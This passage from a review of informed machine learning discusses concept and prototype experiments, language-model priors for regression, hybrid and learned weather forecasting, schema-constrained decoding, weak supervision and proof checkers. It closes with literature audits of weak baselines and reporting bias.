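| Network using CLIP | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts and learns from data how they determine the action. The model used here had about 700 examples with concept labels. CLIP is a model pretrained on images and their captions.

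The two models with rules were less accurate than the plain network on familiar scenes, but they lost only 18 and 10 points after the change, compared with 46 for the plain network. This supports the robustness claim, although the plain network's scores varied widely between runs. The network using CLIP is a counterexample, because it had no rules but lost only 9 points and had the highest score under the emergency rules. Since it has no place to insert a new rule, the most likely explanation is that the old and new rules agree on many of the test scenes.

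The table is also weak evidence that poor concept recognition caused the drop. The concept bottleneck model recognised concepts best but had the lowest score on the shifted data, while the network using CLIP recognised them worst and had the highest. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Bortolotti and colleagues had to estimate the concepts of the plain network and the CLIP network from their internal activity, which adds noise. The concept bottleneck model was also inaccurate before the change, probably because its last layer was too simple for the task. To isolate the effect of concept recognition, researchers would need to compare versions of one model that differ only in how well they recognise concepts.

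### One labelled image per digit

Prototypes, the labelled examples that a network matches new images against, make part of that comparison possible. *Right for the Right Reasons* tests them on MNIST-EvenOdd with one labelled image for each of the ten digits. As a control, the researchers pretrained the original networks on the same ten images and many altered copies of them. The table shows accuracy on the digits and on their sums.

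| Method | Digits, original | Digits, pretrained | Digits, prototypes | Sums, original | Sums, prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic Tensor Networks | 13% | 51% | 95% | 61% | 91% |
| DeepProbLog | 8% | 64% | 97% | 87% | 98% |
| Semantic loss | 8% | 52% | 98% | 99% | 97% |
| CCN+ | 3% | 33% | 96% | 92% | 96% |

The control shows that the ten labels account for part of the improvement and the way the network uses them for much of the rest. With the semantic loss, however, the simpler method of repeating the pretraining before every pass through the data did nearly as well without prototypes, raising digit accuracy to 95%. The same method reached only 27% with Logic Tensor Networks.

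These scores don't separate familiar from unfamiliar pairs. The network with the semantic loss originally got 99% of the sums right while recognising only 8% of the digits, which is plausible only if most of the test pairs were familiar. Better digit recognition should carry over to new pairs, since each digit looks the same in any combination. With 97% digit accuracy, about 94% of unfamiliar sums would be right if the errors are independent. But the benchmark score for sums shows little of this benefit, and with the semantic loss it fell by two points.

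The remedy depends on having labelled examples of every concept. On Kand-Logic, a benchmark with coloured shapes, DeepProbLog with prototypes reached a concept F1 of 0.94 when it had them. The score fell to 0.65 when one concept had no examples and to 0.42 when two had none. Without prototypes, it was 0.25.

It helped much less on real dashcam images. On BDD-OIA, the researchers labelled 126 images with all 21 concepts. DeepProbLog's concept F1 rose from 0.08 to 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.15 between runs, and its action accuracy fell from 77% to 63%. BDD-OIA has no shifted test set, so the researchers could not test whether robustness improved despite the loss of accuracy.

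The labels cause part of the difficulty. Some concepts occur in fewer than 1% of the training images, so a network that always answers "absent" is highly accurate but never detects them. The labels also record only why the car stopped. If a pedestrian crosses in front of a car that is waiting at a red light, the image may have no "pedestrian" label. This inconsistency prevents a prototype from giving a concept a stable meaning.

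### Suggestions from language models for new populations

Langseth and colleagues tested a different kind of knowledge on tables of numbers, such as patient records. They asked language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google how strongly each feature should affect the outcome, for example how much a higher blood sugar level should raise the risk of diabetes. Each of twelve model settings answered 50 times. The average answer μ and its spread σ then entered a regression that minimises

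$$L(\beta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j \frac{(\beta_j-\mu_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2}$$

where L is the loss on the training data, β contains the estimated effects and λ sets the weight of the suggestions. Ordinary regularised regression, the baseline, pulls every effect towards zero instead. Other versions ignored the spread or also used the correlations between answers.

They trained each model on one population and tested it on another. The language models received a description of only the training population. The table compares gains on familiar and shifted data in a single reference run. The first two rows show the reduction in squared error, and the next two show how much better the model ranks people by risk.

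| Data | Change from training to test | Training examples | Gain, familiar data | Gain, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | Newer to older housing | 284 | 13.2% | 11.2% |
| Cancer deaths by county | US South to other regions | 1,106 | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| Heart disease | Cleveland to Hungary and Switzerland | 242 | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Diabetes | Age 29 or under to over 29 | 316 | 3.7% | 1.0% |
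| Income (Adult) | Private sector to other sectors | 27,124 | None | None |

The language models' suggestions raised accuracy on shifted test data for four of the five datasets, but for three of those they helped at least as much on unshifted data. In those three cases the suggestions made up for a small sample, which is better evidence that background knowledge reduces the need for data than that it improves robustness. Only on the cancer data was the gain specific to the shift. Averaged over repeated runs, the best versions reduced error on shifted data by 7.9% for house prices and 2.4% for cancer deaths.

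Langseth and colleagues also gave the regression corrupted suggestions, with the effects assigned to the wrong features or their signs flipped at random. The real suggestions did significantly better in 20 of 24 comparisons, so their content mattered. Some of the benefit may have come from the researchers, however, because their prompts included hints about the expected direction of the main effects. The datasets are also public and well known, so the language models may have been trained on them, including the half that served as shifted data.

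Label shift can produce a false gain, as it did in the diabetes data, where 21% of the younger group and 50% of the older group had the disease. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the suggestions appeared to raise F1 by 0.089, because the informed model predicted diabetes more often. The gain disappeared when Langseth and colleagues chose the threshold for each model separately, using only the training population.

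### How tuning can switch the knowledge off

The null result on the income data may mean either that the suggestions contained nothing useful or that the method could not use them. Langseth and colleagues chose λ by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the training data and tests on the rest. On the income data, the chosen λ was almost zero, so the informed models were practically identical to the baseline.

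A calculation with one effect shows how this can happen even when a suggestion is good. Suppose the true effect is 2 in the training population and 1 in the new one, and a language model suggests 1.2. The estimate from n training examples has a variance of 100/n around 2. The final estimate averages that estimate and the suggestion, weighted to minimize expected error on the training population.

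| Training examples | Weight on the suggestion | Shifted error, no suggestion | Shifted error, chosen weight | Shifted error, suggestion only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 38% | 1.40 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| 27,000 | 0.6% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The errors are expected squared differences from 1, the true effect in the new population. With 250 examples, the estimate is so noisy that the suggestion improves predictions even on familiar data, as well as in the new population. With 27,000 examples, the estimate is almost exactly 2. Moving it towards the suggested 1.2 makes predictions on familiar data worse, so tuning discards the suggestion, although using it alone would nearly eliminate the error in the new population. Discarding it would be right if the suggestion were bad, but familiar data can't show whether it is.

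Tuning avoided the worst suggestions on every dataset but did not find the best. For house prices, the effect of the 48 combinations of language model and regression method ranged from a 2.3% increase in error on the shifted test data to an 11.2% reduction. The combination with the best cross-validation score reduced this error by 2.7%.

The two-stage method for medical and business records has a similar weakness. It keeps the rules that a network already satisfies consistently, but that network is trained mainly on familiar labels, so the method could drop a rule that matters only after the change.

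If a developer has unlabelled inputs from the new population, cross-validation can give more weight to training examples that resemble them. Langseth and colleagues suggest this as future work. This weighting could correct for covariate shift if the two populations overlap enough, but the developer can't detect a concept shift from unlabelled inputs and would still need outside knowledge of whether the relation between inputs and labels has changed.

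## Evidence from systems in use

Weather forecasting provides more evidence than most other deployments because weather services archive their forecasts and can check each one within days. Its models range from physical equations with no learning to neural networks with almost no built-in physics. Other systems in use apply rules to language model output, label training data or check mathematical proofs.

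### A physics solver with learned parts

A conventional weather model solves the equations of fluid motion on a grid. Clouds and other processes smaller than a grid cell need approximate formulas, which experts tune by hand. In *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023) present NeuralGCM, a Google model that keeps the equation solver and replaces the formulas with a neural network. At each step, the solver calculates how large-scale winds move heat and moisture, and the network adds the effects of clouds, radiation and rain in each column of air. The researchers trained the network to reduce the errors of whole forecasts, at first 6 hours long and later up to 5 days, so it learned to work with the solver.

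NeuralGCM is mainly evidence about robustness. Kochkov and colleagues compared it with GraphCast, a purely learned model from Google DeepMind, with both trained on data up to 2017. Over the next five years, GraphCast's errors grew with distance from the training period, while NeuralGCM's showed no clear trend. The solver is a plausible reason for the difference, but the models also differ in architecture, resolution and training loss.

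Simulating a warmer climate is a harder test. When Kochkov and colleagues raised the sea surface temperature by 1 or 2 °C, the simulated atmosphere showed some of the changes that climate scientists expect. At 4 °C its response differed from what they expect, and the simulated climate drifted. A likely reason is that the network learned from recent weather, whereas the equations of motion hold in any climate. The network also receives ordinary temperature and humidity as inputs instead of the climate-invariant quantities that helped other networks extrapolate.

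Long simulations were also unreliable, with only 22 of 37 runs of the historical climate remaining stable for 40 years. A later version, described in *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (2024), learned from satellite measurements of rain and was much more stable. Its developers trained several copies from different random starts and kept the most stable one, so its stability partly reflects that selection.

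*Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside test led from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. The team ran 20 one-year simulations at each of four levels of warming, from 1 to 4 °C, and longer ones at 2 and 4 °C. The changes in global average temperature and rainfall resembled those in physics-based climate models, as did the main wind patterns of the lower atmosphere, but warming at high altitude and winds in the stratosphere differed.

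This result is more favourable than the first, but it has limits. No observations exist for a world 4 °C warmer, so Chen and colleagues could compare NeuralGCM only with other models. They also set the sea temperature themselves, which imposed much of the warming near the surface, and held the average surface pressure fixed to keep the simulation stable. NeuralGCM has no input for greenhouse gases or aerosols, as *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends* (2025) points out, so it can't project the effect of emissions by itself.

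### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

In 2025, India's Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers' Welfare sent about 38 million farmers text messages giving the probability that the monsoon would arrive by certain dates. The forecasts combined NeuralGCM with AIFS, a learned model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) describes the tests that guided the choice of models and how the two models performed that season. The monsoon reached southern India very early and then stalled for more than two weeks. Both models reproduced this pattern in 35-day forecasts that started on 20 May, and both beat the benchmark's baseline on most measures.

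The project shows that a hybrid model can work in real time at low cost and on a very large scale. It doesn't show that the physics solver helped, because AIFS has no solver and also predicted the pause. A single unusual season is also a small sample, and the evaluation comes from people close to the project. A companion paper, *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026), acknowledges help from one of NeuralGCM's developers in running the model on current data.

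### Physical bounds in ECMWF's learned model

AIFS supplies a much cleaner comparison. An early version sometimes predicted negative rainfall, and it sometimes predicted more convective rain, the kind that falls from rising warm air, than rain in total. ECMWF used to clip negative values after the forecast. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, instead put the limits into the output layer and trained the model with them. If r and c are the network's raw outputs, the forecasts are

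$$\text{total rain} = \max(0, r), \qquad \text{convective rain} = \text{total rain} \times \min(1, \max(0, c))$$

Both forecasts are 4 mm when r = 4 mm and c = 1.3, and zero when r = −2 mm. Similar bounds, also hard constraints, keep cloud cover between 0 and 100%.

The new version's rain forecasts were also more accurate, with a four-day forecast roughly as good as a three-day forecast had been. Since the new version also had more training data, more variables and a new training schedule, Moldovan and colleagues tested the effect of the bound on total rain by retraining the model without it. The retrained model's rain forecasts for June to August 2023 were about as good as the old version's, so the bound accounts for most of the improvement. This evidence comes from one retrained model and one season, though operators rarely publish such tests.

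The improvement came more from easier training than from physical insight. The bound lets the network output any negative number where it stays dry, instead of exactly zero. When Moldovan and colleagues removed the bound from the trained model, they found strongly negative values over the Sahara that rose smoothly towards zero near areas of rain. The network had apparently learned to use negative values as a measure of how unlikely rain was. Clipping after training would also have guaranteed compliance, but it could not have produced this effect.

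The bounds are also weak constraints. A forecast of no rain anywhere would satisfy them, and they don't make the model conserve mass or energy. AIFS still predicted too few days with more than 10 mm of rain, which Moldovan and colleagues attribute mainly to a training loss that favours smooth forecasts.

### Forecasts of record-breaking weather

If physical laws make a model robust, they should help most when the weather goes beyond anything in the training data. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested this on temperatures and wind speeds in 2018 and 2020 that broke the local record for the month. They compared HRES, ECMWF's physics-based model, with three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. The learned models mostly had lower errors on ordinary days, but HRES had lower errors on record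 heat, cold and wind at almost all forecast lengths. The further a temperature exceeded the old heat record, the more the learned models underestimated it. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such models can't extrapolate well because they lack physical principles.

The errors have another possible explanation. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the old record is 40 °C, and there is a 20% chance of 42 °C and an 80% chance of 37 °C. The ideal forecast under squared error is 38 °C. If the temperature reaches 42 °C, this forecast is 4 °C too low, even though it was the best one by that measure. HRES predicts one possible course of the weather instead of an average, so it forecasts extremes more often.

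An evaluation that looks only at days when a record fell therefore ignores the false alarms that come with frequent warnings. To address this, Zhang and colleagues added tests that count false alarms, and HRES still did better. But a later paper co-written by Zhang, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found that the ranking depends on the measure. The table shows its results for heat records over land in 2022.

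| Model | Share of records missed | Share of predicted records that were false alarms | Predicted records per actual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES did best when only errors on actual records counted. Aurora, a learned model from Microsoft, generally did best on a score that also counted false alarms, but that score can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss. Biegert and colleagues measured information separately from systematic over- or underprediction and found that all the models contained roughly similar information, though Pangu-Weather contained somewhat less. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) had also corrected each model's systematic errors before comparing the models,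 and found GraphCast and FuXi the most informative in most settings.

Ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that together show how likely each outcome is, avoid much of this difficulty. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two learned ensembles from Google with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat in 2022. For record heat forecast three days ahead, the learned ensembles reduced the squared error of the predicted probabilities by 24% and 21%. Depending on the length of the forecast, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble predicted, compared with 9% to 21% for the learned ensembles.

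These margins depend on what counts as the true temperature. Wessel and colleagues' main results use ECMWF's operational estimate of the weather, which the two learned models were also trained on. When forecasts were compared with weather station measurements, the reductions in error three days ahead fell to 10% and 7%. In comparisons with ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, the physics ensemble did better on records at some forecast lengths.

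In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four learned ensembles on heat, cold and wind. With ERA5 as the reference, all four outperformed the physics ensemble on heat and cold records, but one did worse on wind. The advantage on heat grew for temperatures far beyond the old record, though only 28 observations reached the highest threshold. Much of that advantage came from fewer false alarms, since the physics ensemble, forecasting two days ahead, predicted such extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred. On the 28 observations alone, the predictions of WeatherNext 2, one of the learned ensembles, were 18% worse than those of the physics ensemble.

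The evidence therefore no longer supports the conclusion that a model needs built-in equations to forecast a local heat record. The question is unresolved for wind records. The heat result is weaker evidence against informed machine learning than it seems, because the learned models used physics indirectly through their data. ERA5, their main training data, combines observations with a physics-based model, and their forecasts start from similar estimates of the current weather. A local record may also resemble weather from other places in the training data.

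The comparison is also between physics models that don't learn and learned models without built-in physics, whereas an informed model has both physics and learning. Wessel and colleagues included a simple combination, correcting the physics ensemble with a statistical formula fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. This reduced the error on heat records by 14% and left only 9% to 16% of the records above every ensemble member. NeuralGCM did better than the physics ensemble at most thresholds, but not significantly better on records. That test used air temperature about 1.5 km above sea level in a different year, so its figures aren't comparable with the others. In *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025), NeuralGCM captured the general course of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave up to six days ahead, but the peak it forecast eight days ahead was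 about 6 °C too low.

### Language models that must follow a schema

Software often needs a language model's output in a fixed format, such as JSON, a common text format for data. A schema states which fields must appear and what each may contain. A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, after giving every token in its vocabulary a probability. To enforce a schema, a separate program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output, sets the probabilities of all the others to zero, which is called masking, and rescales the rest. If the schema requires a whole number after "age", the model can write a digit but not "unknown".

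*Think Inside the JSON* (2025) states that masking guarantees complete adherence to the schema, and notes that OpenAI promises this for schemas that developers supply. But the constraint covers only the form of the output, so an age can fit the schema and still be incorrect.

Masking resembles semantic conditioning, but it rescales probabilities token by token instead of comparing whole outputs, which can change the answer. Suppose a parcel's status must be either "delivered" or "not sent". As the first word, the model gives "delivered" a probability of 0.4 and "not" 0.6. After "not", it gives "known" 0.95 and "sent" 0.05, so the complete answer "not sent" has a probability of 0.03. Conditioning on whole answers would choose "delivered" with a probability of 0.40/0.43 = 93%. Masking allows "not" as the first word because one valid answer begins with it, and then allows only "sent" to follow,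 so the output is "not sent" 60% of the time.

A schema may also make an answer worse by requiring the result before the model has written out its reasoning. Defenders of masking can reply that a better schema would put a reasoning field first and include "not known" among the valid answers. The dispute is therefore partly about badly designed schemas, which masking forces the model to follow.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) gave 21 models a schema in the prompt without enforcing it. Every model produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none filled in more than 80.4% of the values correctly. A smaller test on 115 audio-based tasks compared three models with and without the provider enforcing the schema.

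| Model | Valid JSON, prompt only | Valid JSON, enforced | Correct values, prompt only | Correct values, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 95.6% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% | 86.9% | 19.0% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% | 80.8% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

Enforcing the schema had little effect on the values, which is evidence against serious harm on tasks of this kind. The test is too small to detect modest effects, and it doesn't show how enforcement affects long chains of reasoning. The prompt included the schema in both conditions, so the comparison measures only the added effect of enforcing it.

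More surprisingly, enforcement didn't produce 100% valid output, and GPT-5.4 produced about seven fewer valid outputs with it. Masking can't complete an output that stops at a length limit, and a service may not support every feature of a schema, but the published figures don't show what caused the failures. A guarantee proved for the masking algorithm may not hold for a commercial service that uses it. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,000 schemas from real use for *JSONSchemaBench*, partly to test how many kinds of constraint six enforcement systems can handle.

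### Labels written as rules at Google

Snorkel DryBell, a system that Google tested in the late 2010s, is an early industrial example of using background knowledge to reduce the need for hand-labelled data. According to *Snorkel DryBell* (2018), its users wrote labelling functions, short programs that give an unlabelled example a tentative label or abstain. One function might label a web page "cars" if it contains the word "engine". The system estimated how reliable each function was and combined their outputs into a probability for each label. It then trained a second model on these probabilities.

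The system estimated the reliability from how often the functions agreed, without any correct labels. For a simple case, suppose that three functions choose between two labels, make independent errors, are equally accurate on both labels and do better than chance. If two of them have accuracies a₁ and a₂, the share of examples on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree is

$$m_{12} = (2a_1 - 1)(2a_2 - 1)$$

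If the first and second functions agree on 74% of examples, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, then the agreement rate minus the disagreement rate is 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24 for the three pairs. With a₁ as the first function's accuracy, 2a₁ − 1 = √(0.48 × 0.32/0.24) = 0.8, so the first function is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% for the second and 70% for the third. If two functions make the same mistakes, they agree more often and appear more accurate than they are.

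On data representative of Google's production tasks, the system replaced tens of thousands of hand-labelled examples. This is direct evidence that it reduces the need for hand labels, but not that it reduces work by as much, because experts had to write the functions. The functions could also use internal resources that were too slow or too private for the final product. If some of those resources were trained models, part of the labelling had already been done to train them.

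Pretrained models can now do much of what labelling functions do, as several did together in the 2025 experiments on image classification. This approach still pools imperfect labels but no longer uses written rules. It does not count as informed machine learning under the survey's definition, because the knowledge in a pretrained model has no explicit formal representation.

### Proof checkers that accept or reject answers

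A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a mathematical proof against fixed rules of logic. A language model can write a proof in Lean's language and use the error messages to correct it. Developers can also train the model on accepted proofs, or reward it for each one in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Marra and colleagues report that developers of frontier models use such tools both to train the models and to help them answer questions. They cite Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and agents that work with Lean as prominent examples.

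Unless a proof checker has a bug, every mathematical proof it accepts follows the rules of logic, which comes close to compliance by design. But as with other rules, the guarantee covers only the formal statement. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 when both numbers are typed as natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook may not mean what its author intended.

A checker's effect on a model's ability to find proofs is harder to measure, because systems with a checker usually make many attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with a probability of 10%, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%. The extra attempts produce the proof, and the checker identifies it. A fair baseline would have the same number of attempts and another way to choose among them, such as a second model that judges the proofs. To isolate the checker's effect on training,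 developers would also have to train a copy of the model without the checker's verdicts.

It is debatable whether any of this counts as informed machine learning. The rules of logic are formal, they existed before training, and they enter the process explicitly, as the survey by von Rueden and colleagues requires. A checker that blocks invalid proofs also applies knowledge to the final hypothesis, the last point at which the survey says it can enter. But the rules are the same for every theorem and don't show how to prove a particular one. During training, the checker mostly marks the model's own attempts as valid or invalid, much like the labels in ordinary active learning, which the survey excludes. A model that learned only from these marks would also have one source of information instead of two. The case for inclusion is therefore stronger when the checker filters answers than when it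 supplies rewards.

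## What the reviews of the literature found

Individual experiments and systems may not be typical, so reviews of many papers are a useful check. Most reviews of informed machine learning only sort methods into types, but two go further. One review of language processing research counts how often researchers reported the promised benefits, and an audit of fluid simulation research examines whether the reported gains came from fair comparisons.

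### Which methods researchers use

The 2019 version of the survey by von Rueden and colleagues sorts papers by the form of the knowledge and where it enters the pipeline. The most common combination is logic rules that shape the hypothesis set, with 12 papers. In the learning algorithm, 11 papers use human feedback and eight use logic rules. Another eight use simulation results in the training data.

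Only eight papers in the survey by von Rueden and colleagues apply knowledge to the final hypothesis, while more than 40 each apply it to the hypothesis set and the learning algorithm. None of the eight uses logic rules. Yet in later experiments by Ledaguenel and colleagues, applying logic rules to the final hypothesis produced most of the gain in accuracy. The number of papers on a method is therefore a poor guide to how well it works. Von Rueden and colleagues did not measure accuracy, data savings or rule violations, and they don't claim to have covered all the research.

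A later review, *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024), has the same limit. It classifies 117 methods for adding symbolic knowledge to a model by what they are for, how they work and whether software is available.

### How many methods guarantee compliance

The 2022 survey by Giunchiglia and colleagues compares 36 methods for using logical constraints and describes only five as guaranteeing compliance: HEX, C-HMCNN, CCN, NESTER and MultiPlexNet. AWX is arguably a sixth, since its predictions can't violate a hierarchy.

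The guarantees cover different kinds of rule. HEX and C-HMCNN handle simple relations between two labels, such as "sharks are fish". CCN, the predecessor of CCN+, accepts rules with several conditions. NESTER passes the network's outputs to a constraint solver. MultiPlexNet splits a rule into alternative cases and gives the network a separate output layer for each. Giunchiglia and colleagues describe no such guarantee for any of the nine methods that accept both "for all" and "there exists" in rules.

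The survey also marks methods whose developers set out to reduce data needs or improve on the best earlier results, but these marks are not independent evidence that the developers succeeded.

The count is now out of date. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) lists newer layers that can enforce constraints with separate permitted ranges. For example, a pump might have to run either below 20 or above 50 revolutions per second to avoid damaging vibrations. Such a constraint is difficult because a value between two permitted speeds, such as 10 and 60, may be forbidden. *DisjunctiveNet* (2026) says that penalties are still common and that MultiPlexNet can't represent a rule that changes with the input.

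### Reported benefits in language processing

In *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* (2022), Hamilton, Nayak and colleagues examined systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning to process text. A keyword search of three years of peer-reviewed work gave 21,462 results, of which they kept the 1,902 from prominent publishers. Two researchers screened a sample separately and often disagreed about what to include, with an agreement score of 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then wrote a shared glossary, went through all the papers again and discussed each disagreement. This left 181 papers for closer reading, of which they kept 59.

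For each study, the reviewers recorded which of five goals its authors reported meeting. Two of the goals, learning from less data and generalising to out-of-distribution data, are also claimed benefits of informed machine learning. None of the five concerns compliance with rules.

| Goal | Studies that reported meeting it | Share of the 59 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34 | 58% |
| Interpretability | 20 | 34% |
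| Learning from less data | 15 | 25% |
| Out-of-distribution generalisation | 15 | 25% |
| Transfer to a new domain | 12 | 20% |
| None of the five | 12 | 20% |

Hamilton and colleagues had suggested that reasoning would be the way to reach the other goals, but 13 of the 34 studies that reported reasoning reported none of the other goals. They answer the question in their title with "we are not there yet".

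The figures, including the 25% for learning from less data, don't show how often the methods succeed or fail. A study counts as missing a goal even if its authors never tested for it, and the reviewers took the authors' word for every goal they reported meeting.

All 59 studies in the review reported performance at or above the benchmarks they used. This may mean that every system worked, or that researchers did not publish the ones that failed. Nearly every study used a different dataset, so nobody can compare the systems. More than 80% of the studies lacked source code or details of the computing environment.

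The abstract also concludes, more strongly than the data support, that systems with logic compiled into the network met the most goals. In the review's breakdown, these systems met 29.5% of the possible goals, compared with 40% for systems in which a network and a separate reasoner exchange results. The second group has only nine studies, and Hamilton and colleagues concede that there are too few results for definite conclusions.

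### Weak baselines in fluid simulation

Engineers simulate the flow of air and water by solving differential equations with conventional solvers, and many researchers have trained neural networks to do this faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, checked whether the networks really were faster. They looked for every paper available by April 2023 that both solved a fluid-related equation with machine learning and compared the speed or amount of computation with a conventional solver's. They found 358 candidates in the publication lists of 258 researchers and among the papers that cite two key articles, and 82 met their criteria. Of these, 76 reported that machine learning beat the conventional solver, four reported that it did worse, and two reported similar or mixed results.

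McGreivy and Hakim judged the 76 favourable comparisons by two rules. The first is to compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. A conventional solver can run faster but less accurately on a coarser grid. In a two-dimensional flow, a grid four times as coarse in each direction has a sixteenth of the cells and usually allows time steps four times as long, so the solver does 1/64 of the work. Suppose a solver takes 64 seconds on a fine grid and a less accurate network takes 2 seconds, so the network seems 32 times as fast. If the solver matches the network's accuracy on the coarse grid, it takes 1 second, half the network's time.

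The second rule is to choose an efficient conventional method for the given equation. Some methods are orders of magnitude faster than others, and picking the right one takes expertise that machine learning researchers may not have.

Of the 76 papers, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, 2 were doubtful and 14 passed. McGreivy and Hakim gave a pass when they were unsure, so the count of weak baselines is conservative. The papers that passed tended to report smaller gains.

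They also repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the conventional solver won seven. The table shows four of the ten.

| System | Reported result | Result with a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator, two-dimensional flow | Up to 1,000 times as fast | 7 times as fast |
| DeepONet, a moving wave | 24 times as fast | 10 times slower |
| Physics-informed DeepONet, Burgers' equation | Up to 1,000 times as fast | 10 times slower |
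| Flow solver with learned parts | Up to 80 times as fast | Slightly slower |

The original comparison for the Fourier neural operator used a solver on a grid of 256 by 256 points. McGreivy and Hakim's solver, which describes the flow inside each cell with polynomials, needed only 7 by 7 cells for similar accuracy. The last two systems in the table are the most relevant to informed machine learning because both combine learning with explicit physics. The developers of the last one later repeated their comparison with a stronger solver and found that it was faster than a similar learned solver.

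Even a real gain in speed may not save time overall, because someone has to generate the training data and train the network. If these two steps take C_data and C_train, the conventional solver takes t_B per simulation, and the network is s times as fast, then the network pays off only after

$$N = \frac{C_{data} + C_{train}}{t_B\,(1 - 1/s)}$$

simulations. With 100 hours of preparation, a solver that takes one minute and a network that is seven times as fast, N is 7,000. A network might be worthwhile for an engineer who tests thousands of wing shapes, but not for one who tests fifty.

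The ratings involve judgement. McGreivy and Hakim emailed each paper's authors and received 15 replies about 23 papers. Seven respondents agreed with the assessment, six disagreed and two supplied more information. The replies led to changes in six of the 76 entries.

### Signs of reporting bias

To estimate how often researchers report only their successes, McGreivy and Hakim examined 400 papers that cite a prominent article on learned flow solvers. They could classify the results reported in 232 of the abstracts as positive or negative. Of these abstracts, 220 (95%) reported only positive results, 12 reported both positive and negative results, and none reported only negative results. In the main review, they found papers that gave running times for some equations but not others, and three papers that named a weaker baseline in the abstract than in the main text.

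Their most striking comparison is between the 76 favourable papers and 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which are usually much slower than conventional solvers. The reference data in those 60 papers came from such solvers, so the researchers must have seen the difference. Speed or computing requirements relative to a conventional solver were mentioned in 80% of the abstracts in the first group but only 8% in the second. Only 12% of the papers in the second group mentioned them anywhere.

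The gap between the groups makes the bias look larger than it is. Papers in the first group had to compare speed or cost with a conventional solver, but those in the second did not. McGreivy and Hakim also left out eight papers that claimed physics-informed networks were faster. The 12% is still evidence of bias on its own, because about seven in eight papers omitted a weakness that their authors almost certainly knew about.

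### How far the audit applies elsewhere

The 79% figure is not an estimate for informed machine learning as a whole. McGreivy and Hakim excluded weather, climate and inverse problems (estimating unknown quantities from measurements). They also left physics-informed networks out of the main count because conventional solvers were already known to beat them. Many of the networks they included learned only from simulation results, so they do not count as informed machine learning under the definition by von Rueden and colleagues.

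But weak baselines can mislead in the same way elsewhere. For example, the semantic loss experiment on digits used a network without convolutional layers as a baseline, and the power-grid tests used DC3, where a conventional solver was a much stronger competitor.

Reproducibility problems are also common in other sciences that use machine learning. McGreivy and Hakim cite a review by Kapoor and Narayanan that collected evidence of such problems in 294 papers across 17 fields. McGreivy and Hakim recommend that researchers preregister experiments, publish negative results and test methods on challenge problems set by experts in the field. A short article in the same journal, *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers* (2024), followed two months after the audit. He and Yuan's preregistered 2026 experiment on physics-informed networks had mixed results.

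### Two assessments from 2026

Marra and colleagues wrote their 2026 paper after a workshop held that October by the CNRS, France's national research organisation. The paper presents a working group's views and is not a systematic review. They ask what explicit knowledge can still add now that neural models are so strong, and their answers are efficiency, constraints, certification and explanations.

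In the review, efficiency means using smaller models for tasks that don't need a large general one, which would save money, energy and computing power. Logical knowledge might let smaller models learn from less data. The review calls this a "research hypothesis", although experiments on particular tasks, such as digit addition, already support it.

Claims about constraints and certification are better supported, because developers can prove that a model complies with a formal rule. Certification here means checking the requirements whenever the model operates, instead of evaluating it once. If a full check takes too much computation, developers can calculate an upper limit on the probability of a violation, certify individual components, or restrict the guarantee to stated operating conditions. According to Marra and colleagues, researchers don't yet know when guarantees for the components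 extend to the whole system.

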